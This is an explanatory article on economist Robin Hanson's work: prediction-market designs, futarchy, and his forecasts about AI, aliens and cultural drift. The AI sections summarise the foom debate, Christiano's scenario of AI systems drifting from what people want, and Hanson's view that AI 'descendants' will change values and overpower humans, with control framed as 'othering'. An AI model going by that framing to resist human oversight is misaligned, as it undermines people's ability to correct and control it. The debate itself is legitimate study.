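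The choice of b is a compromise. With b = 1,000, Ann's 50 shares would move the price only to 0.51. Large traders would then find it worthwhile to trade, but the sponsor could lose $693.

The rule is also cheap for the sponsor when people want to bet on combinations of events. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. With b = 100, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 1,024, or $693, on a market covering all of them, the same as on ten separate markets. The combined market also lets traders bet on how the questions are connected.

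The two papers that set out this work are among Hanson's most cited, and several firms adopted the design, but some users found it hard to follow. Leslie Fine of Crowdcast, which sold forecasting software to businesses, wrote on Midas Oracle that her firm had dropped the rule. She said that in her first month at the company she had received an "astounding" number of messages asking how pricing worked and how to make money.

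### The Policy Analysis Market

From 2001 to 2003, Hanson worked with John Ledyard, his former adviser at Caltech, and others on the Policy Analysis Market for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The market would have let people bet on political instability, economic growth and military activity in eight Middle Eastern countries, and on combinations of these. Bets on combinations mattered because officials want to know how events depend on each other, for example how much more likely unrest in Saudi Arabia would be if American troops left.

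According to Wescott, the project was within months of taking bets, each of less than $100. On 28 July 2003, senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked it as a market in terrorism. They found the idea of betting on deaths repugnant, and critics said terrorists might profit from their own attacks. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day. *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, Hanson's record of his media appearances, lists him on two national news channels that afternoon.

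The worry about profit was weak, since nobody would plan an attack to win a $100 bet, but the moral objection did not depend on the size of the bets. The project was also politically vulnerable before the senators spoke, because it belonged to the same DARPA office as Total Information Awareness, a plan to search personal data for signs of terrorism. The Senate had already voted to cut that plan's funding over privacy concerns.

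An online exchange soon offered bets on whether John Poindexter, the head of that office, would leave office by the end of August. On 31 July the price jumped to about 80 percent within minutes of the first reports that he would resign, hours before most people had heard. It then drifted back towards 50, but closed at 96 on 12 August, when he announced he would leave on the 29th.

Hanson later statistically analyzed the press coverage in a study whose title states its finding, "The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market". The result is weaker evidence than an outsider's study would be, because he was judging articles about his own project and chose which signs counted as being well informed.

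### DAGGRE and SciCast

From 2010 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded two prediction markets on combinations of events at George Mason. DAGGRE covered world politics, and SciCast covered science and technology. Hanson worked on both with Kathryn Laskey, Charles Twardy and others.

The main technical problem was that a hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ combinations of answers, too many for any computer to price one by one. The team used Bayesian networks, which store only the direct links between questions. If each question depends directly on at most three others, a hundred questions need at most 800 probabilities, eight for each. A trader can then say that one event has a 70 percent chance if a second event happens, and back this with a bet. The market cancels the bet if the second event does not happen. The program updates the probabilities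 for every related question and calculates the least the trader could end up with, so that nobody bets more than they can pay.

These papers have had much less influence than the original design. By Hanson's count in April 2022, the most cited had 16 citations, compared with 557 for his 2003 paper on markets in combinations.

### Futarchy

Hanson's most ambitious use for such markets is futarchy, a form of government he proposed in 2000. Citizens would vote on what they want, and their representatives would turn this into a numerical measure of national welfare. The government would then use markets to choose policies.

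1. Someone proposes a policy.
2. One market estimates what welfare will be if the policy becomes law, and another what it will be if the policy fails.
3. If the first estimate is clearly higher, the policy becomes law.
4. The exchange cancels all the bets in the market whose condition did not come true. The other bets pay out years later, according to measured welfare.

Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so neatly, and wrote in 2007 that he "would bet against the future of futarchy". Other critics worry that rich traders could manipulate the prices. Hanson replied in a 2009 paper with Ryan Oprea, "A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy". They argue that when someone pushes a price away from the truth, others can profit by correcting it, which gives them a reason to become better informed. The argument holds only if those traders have enough money to push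 the price back and can tell that it is wrong.

A deeper objection is that the prices may reflect correlation and not causation. Suppose a policy has no effect. The economy is equally likely to be strong, with welfare at 70, or weak, with welfare at 50. Ministers know which it is, but traders do not. Ministers adopt the policy in 80 percent of strong economies and 20 percent of weak ones. Traders who learn only that the policy became law should expect welfare of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66. If they learn only that it was rejected, they should expect 54. The difference in prices would be 12 points, even though the policy has no effect on welfare.

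Hanson replies that this happens only when the people deciding know something that the traders don't. In a full futarchy, prices determine the decision, so ministers have less room to act on secrets. Where officials still decide, he would let them and other insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know before they decide. He would also decide a small share of cases at random. A random decision reveals nothing about the economy, so if bets paid out only in those cases, the price in both markets in the example would be 60. But if that share were 5 percent, the exchange would cancel 95 percent of bets, and traders would have much less reason to do research.

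Hanson now advises groups that are trying futarchy on a small scale. One of them is MetaDAO, which runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It measures an organisation's welfare by the price of the organisation's digital token. To decide on a proposal, people trade the token for several days in two markets, one where trades count only if the proposal passes and one where they count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is sufficiently higher in the first market. This gives quick results and avoids the difficulty of defining national welfare, so success would be little evidence that a country could govern itself this way.

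### His standing among economists

Hanson's academic influence comes mostly from prediction markets. His vita listed 5,244 citations in April 2022, and his current biography lists 6,958. A 2008 article in *Science* calling for looser legal limits on prediction markets accounted for 525 of the 5,244, but it had 22 authors, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow, Thomas Schelling and Vernon Smith. The 2013 journal article on futarchy had 161.

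The people Wescott interviewed in 2016 mostly admired Hanson, though many were friends or allies. Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute, called him "perhaps the most original thinker out there in the social sciences today". His lunch companions at George Mason were more critical. John Nye said Hanson's love of generalisation made him ignore details and led to some good ideas and some crazy ones. Bryan Caplan thought economists would accept one strange interest if the rest of Hanson's work were normal, but he had "seven or more weird things". Hanson answered that he was rolling more dice, so one was more likely to come out right. He also told Wescott he was the lowest-paid tenure-track economist in his department.

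Outside economics, many people know him for two posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In 2010 he compared a woman deceiving a man about whether he fathered her child with what he called "gentle silent rape", and asked why society punishes the second so much more severely. He later added a warning to the post but kept the phrase. In 2014 the Bloomberg columnist Noah Smith cited the post in an article about bias against women in economics, and regretted that other economists had not protested.

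Hanson published the other post, "Two Types of Envy", in April 2018, days after a man killed ten people with a van in Toronto. The killer identified with "incels", an online movement of men resentful at not having sex. Hanson asked why people who worry about unequal incomes care so little about unequal access to sex. Jordan Weissmann asked in *Slate* whether Hanson was America's creepiest economist, and Jia Tolentino called the post a "flippantly dehumanizing thought experiment" in the *New Yorker*. Alexandra Scaggs of the *Financial Times* objected that he treated sex as a commodity.

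In June Hanson replied that he had never proposed that anyone was entitled to sex, and that he was more interested in sexual inequality in general than in the incel movement. This answers the charge that he wanted to force women to do anything, but not Scaggs's objection, because in comparing sex with income he still treats it as something a society might share out.

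## What has he argued about the future of AI, and how have his forecasts fared?

Hanson wrote about the future of AI mostly outside economics journals. In November 2006 he started Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people's reasoning goes wrong. The other main writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who works on keeping very powerful AI from doing harm. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog.

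The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects, sponsored the blog in its early years. Hanson was a research associate there until it closed in 2024. His biography gives no starting date, but he must have started in 2005 or later, since Nick Bostrom founded the institute that year.

### The foom debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog about what they came to call "foom", a fast jump in one AI system's ability through self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from unimportant to unstoppable in weeks or less. The collected posts also include replies from Carl Shulman and James Miller.

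Hanson began with an imaginary investment pitch from UberTool, a company that plans to build a set of tools that improve one another, keep them to itself, and outgrow the rest of the world economy. He expected most investors to turn it down. The closest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help his own team build better ones. Engelbart's ideas were excellent, but his team never got far ahead of others, and other organisations adopted the ideas over the following decades.

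Hanson generally thinks that ability grows through many small innovations spread over many firms. Firms buy most of what they need from others and copy each other's successes. Even a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work. He gave his evidence in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He argued that if progress came mainly from a few breakthroughs, a few papers should collect most of the citations, but in every academic field the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. Similarly, the biggest jumps in the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 add up to only a small part of the total improvement.

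Yudkowsky replied that in all these cases, including Engelbart's tools, the brains of the people involved stayed the same. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. If each generation of neutrons is slightly smaller than the last, the reaction dies out. The reactor's builders raised the ratio of each generation to the one before it to 1.0006, enough to double the reaction about every 1,155 generations, each lasting a fraction of a second. The ratio's slow rise up to that point would have given little warning of this growth.

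He also pointed to human evolution, since our brains are not very different from a chimpanzee's, yet humans took over the planet. Hanson answers that humans owe their success to language and accumulated culture, which several modest changes in the brain made possible.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thinks it is mostly a large collection of fairly specialised tools, which would mean nobody can improve all of them at once. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to improve performance almost everywhere. Historical trends favour Hanson, but they cannot settle what would happen with a new kind of inventor.

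### *The Age of Em*

Hanson expected the whole economy to accelerate suddenly. In his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, he attributes this to brain emulations, or ems. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Making one would take a very detailed brain scan, good models of each type of brain cell, and a lot of computing power, but nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson guessed that ems might arrive within the next century or so, before programmers could write software as capable as a person.

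He then applied standard economics to workers that anyone can copy. If a skilled em earned $5,000 a month and the hardware, energy and cooling to run it cost $1,000, people could profit by running more copies until competition pushed the wage down to about $1,000. Employers would copy only the most productive people, so most ems would descend from perhaps a few hundred humans. Ordinary humans could not live on such wages and would have to live on investments, whose value would grow very quickly.

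The growth comes from the same source. Today, extra machines bring diminishing gains unless there are more people to use them, and raising a worker takes about twenty years. In the em economy, factories could make workers as fast as they make machines.

Hanson based his growth rate forecast on history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first change and 67 times faster at the second. A third change of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, hence his figure of about a month. An economy that doubled monthly would be 4,096 times larger after a year. The wage argument is solid if its premise holds, but the growth figure is based on only two earlier transitions.

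Hanson offered the book as one scenario worth studying closely. He expected its analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of the possible futures where its main assumptions held, and in a smaller share of all possible futures.

### How far had AI come in twenty years?

Ems could come first only if ordinary AI progressed slowly. Hanson's main evidence of slow progress was a set of estimates, by him and other experienced researchers, of how far their areas of AI had come in the previous twenty years. He could judge his own area because he had worked in it until 1993. When he presented the AutoClass paper at the field's main conference, a listener asked how his work could be AI, since it used mathematics. Twenty-one years later, in August 2012, he attended a conference on probability in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most there was a program that described short videos in sentences.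 Human judges rated 26.7 percent of the sentences true, and 7.9 percent both worth saying and about something the video showed.

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson guessed that his area of AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. Other veterans at a conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to experts he met elsewhere.

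The calculation divides 20 years by the fraction of progress made in that time, then subtracts the 20 years already past. At 5 percent, the total is 400 years, with 380 remaining. At 10 percent, 180 years remain. Counting from 2012, this gives dates between 2192 and 2392, so Hanson's "at least a century" was cautious. Some later answers were very different.

| Subfield | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
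|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* checked the method against a larger survey from 2016. The 15 or so answers Hanson collected gave a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI, which is what an answer of 5 percent in 2012 implies. The larger survey, with 107 usable answers, gave 36 years. Hanson suggested that the difference might be because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. That explains part of the difference, since the median in the larger survey was 142 years among the eight people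 with that much experience and 24 years among those with less than ten years.

Hanson thinks experienced researchers are the best judges of how much work remains. He told AI Impacts that newcomers see a program win at the board game Go and think human-level AI must be near, while veterans can list the simplifications that made the problem easier. But veterans' estimates average progress over two decades, so they give recent progress less weight.

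This matters because the calculation assumes a constant rate. Suppose a field covered 5 percent of the distance in the 20 years to 2012, at a steady pace, and the pace then doubled every five years. The remaining 380 years would shrink to about 29. In the autumn of 2012, weeks after Hanson's post, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started a boom in neural networks. By 2015 and 2016, some of the people he asked reported that progress had accelerated over the last few years. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents reported an acceleration in their own field.

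### Jobs and automation

Hanson also looked for signs of rapid change in the labour market. In "Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis" (2020), Keller Scholl and Hanson used 1,505 expert reports on automation levels in 832 kinds of American job from 1999 to 2019 to test which features of a job predicted how automated it was. The 25 best predictors, such as whether machines set the pace of the work, together explained about 55 percent of the variation. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained only about 15 percent.

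The best predictors of automation did not change over the twenty years, as they should have if a new kind of automation had been spreading. Increases in automation also did not predict changes in pay or employment. Scholl and Hanson concluded that there was no sign yet of a revolution, and that workers had little to fear if one came. The first conclusion fits their data well, but the second is much weaker because they had no data on the kind of automation a revolution would bring.

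### Should work on AI risk wait?

In the 2019 interview, Hanson accepted that AI would one day deserve a lot of attention, but thought it was too early to put much effort into its risks. He argued that people would know more later and have more resources. He expected problems to show up in concrete systems in time to fix them. He also worried that if people raised the alarm too soon, the public would learn to ignore it.

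He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He said it makes sense to build up a research field shortly before it is needed, but not if the timing is wrong by a factor of ten.

Hanson used a simple calculation to explain why foom would be a good reason to start early. If human-level AI is on average two centuries away and will arrive in a single leap, the chance of it arriving is about half a percent every year, or 2.5 percent over the next five years, which would justify some work immediately. If it will arrive through thousands of small steps, and most of them remain, the chance for the next five years is close to zero.

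In a 2023 essay he put the probability of a foom disaster at much less than one percent, because it requires many unusual things to happen together. The advance would have to be sudden, improve almost every ability and stay secret within one project. The system would also have to become an agent with its own plans, and its goals would have to change radically without its owners noticing. For example, six independent conditions with a 30 percent chance each would all hold only 0.07 percent of the time. But the conditions are probably related, since a system that was good at improving itself might well advance suddenly and broadly. Multiplying their chances would then give too low a figure.

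In "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a danger that does not depend on foom. In his scenario, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI systems trained to hit measurable targets. The systems get better at hitting them while the results move away from what people want, and society comes to depend on the systems too heavily to change course.

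Hanson read this as a claim about the agency problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who works for you to act in your interest. He objected that research has not found this problem to be worse when the agent is smarter. Christiano replied that he had not been making a claim about agency problems. Hanson's objection also assumes that employers can still judge results well enough to reward good work, and Christiano worried that they would lose this ability.

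Hanson also opposes early action because he thinks fear of nuclear accidents led to rules that stopped most of the benefits of nuclear power, and that fear of AI could likewise block its benefits. He also says that people who worry about AI are "othering" it, or treating it as a hostile outsider because it is different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took this charge seriously in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), and agreed that the wish to control AI can go wrong. But someone can reject prejudice against AIs and still want evidence about how a particular system will behave before giving it power.

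Hanson has kept to these views. A post called "Don't Other AIs" appeared on *Overcoming Bias* in September 2026. In another recent post, *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, and that AI may only bring that future sooner. Descendants have always changed their values and eventually gained the power to win conflicts with their ancestors, and he expects AIs, as humanity's descendants, to do the same. Preventing this would take powers over descendants that no earlier generation had. He sees a danger to workers, since AIs that could do nearly all jobs would push wages far below what humans need to live. He advises people to insure against sudden job loss.

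### The forecasts and AI in 2026

In the same post, Hanson writes that "recent events haven't actually taught us that much more about this topic". This is hard to accept about the speed of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public systems, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

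At that pace, systems would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, or about a working year, in less than two years. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so the trend can't be used to predict when robots will match human hands. Still, Hanson's timeline now looks far too long. His method gave a date at least 180 years after 2012 for a typical subfield, and he was still saying "at least a century" in 2019.

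His doubts about sudden local jumps have held up better. A steady doubling is very fast, but no single project has suddenly left all the others behind, and several companies have systems near the front. However, Yudkowsky's prediction was about AI that can take over the work of improving itself, and a smooth trend before AI can do that does not rule out a jump afterwards. Hanson's picture of intelligence as many specialised tools also looks weaker now, because a single system writes programs, proves theorems and answers questions about medicine.

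The evidence is against the premise of *The Age of Em* that emulations of human brains, or "ems", will arrive before other kinds of advanced AI. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while systems trained on text and other data already do a good deal of skilled work. The book's argument about wages may still apply, because an AI worker is as easy to copy as an em, but its predictions based on ems' human personalities do not.

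Hanson's case for waiting depended on a long timeline. He thinks people should build up a field shortly before they need it, so by his reasoning they should start now if human-level AI is years rather than centuries away.

Hanson likes to back his opinions with bets, for the same reason he favours prediction markets. He bet against human-level AI with Calum Chace, an English writer on AI, in a wager due to be judged on 23 July 2026. There seems to be no public record of how they settled it.

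### Aliens and cultural drift

Hanson's best-known idea about the very long term is the Great Filter, from a 1998 essay. The universe has a vast number of planets, but nobody has seen a civilisation spreading across it, so something must stop dead matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilisation. The obstacle may lie behind us, for example if life almost never begins. If it lies ahead, our prospects are poor. Evidence that life begins easily would be bad news, because it would rule out one of the obstacles we might already have passed.

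In 2021 Hanson and three co-authors turned this into a mathematical model of "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand quickly and visibly change the space they take over. If advanced life requires n very unlikely steps in a row, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would be a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Many small stars will last for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear far in the future, and humans seem to have appeared strangely early.

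The model's explanation is that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for newcomers, so a civilisation like ours can only arise early. It has three unknowns, and the team estimated each from a different fact:

- the number of hard steps, from the history of life on Earth
- how often grabby civilisations appear, from the date at which humans appeared
- how fast they expand, from the absence of any in our sky

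We would see slowly expanding civilisations long before they reached us, and we see none, so they must expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The second estimate is the weakest because it treats humanity's date as typical of such civilisations, when it is the only date we have.

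Hanson's recent work is about a nearer danger, cultural drift, which he sees as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. In the past, he argues, there were many small cultures that changed slowly, and those with harmful customs tended to die out. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, they change faster, and failure rarely eliminates them. Strong competition between companies still keeps customs at work useful, but customs in love, parenting and government face much less competition and can drift in harmful directions for a long time. In October 2026 he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find a gentler way to weed out bad customs.

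One reader of *AI is Acceleration* objected that "adaptive" has no clear meaning for a culture. If it means lasting, the older cultures were not adaptive either, since modern culture replaced them. Low fertility is Hanson's best counterexample to this objection, because a culture can attract people from rival cultures and still have too few children to replace its own members.
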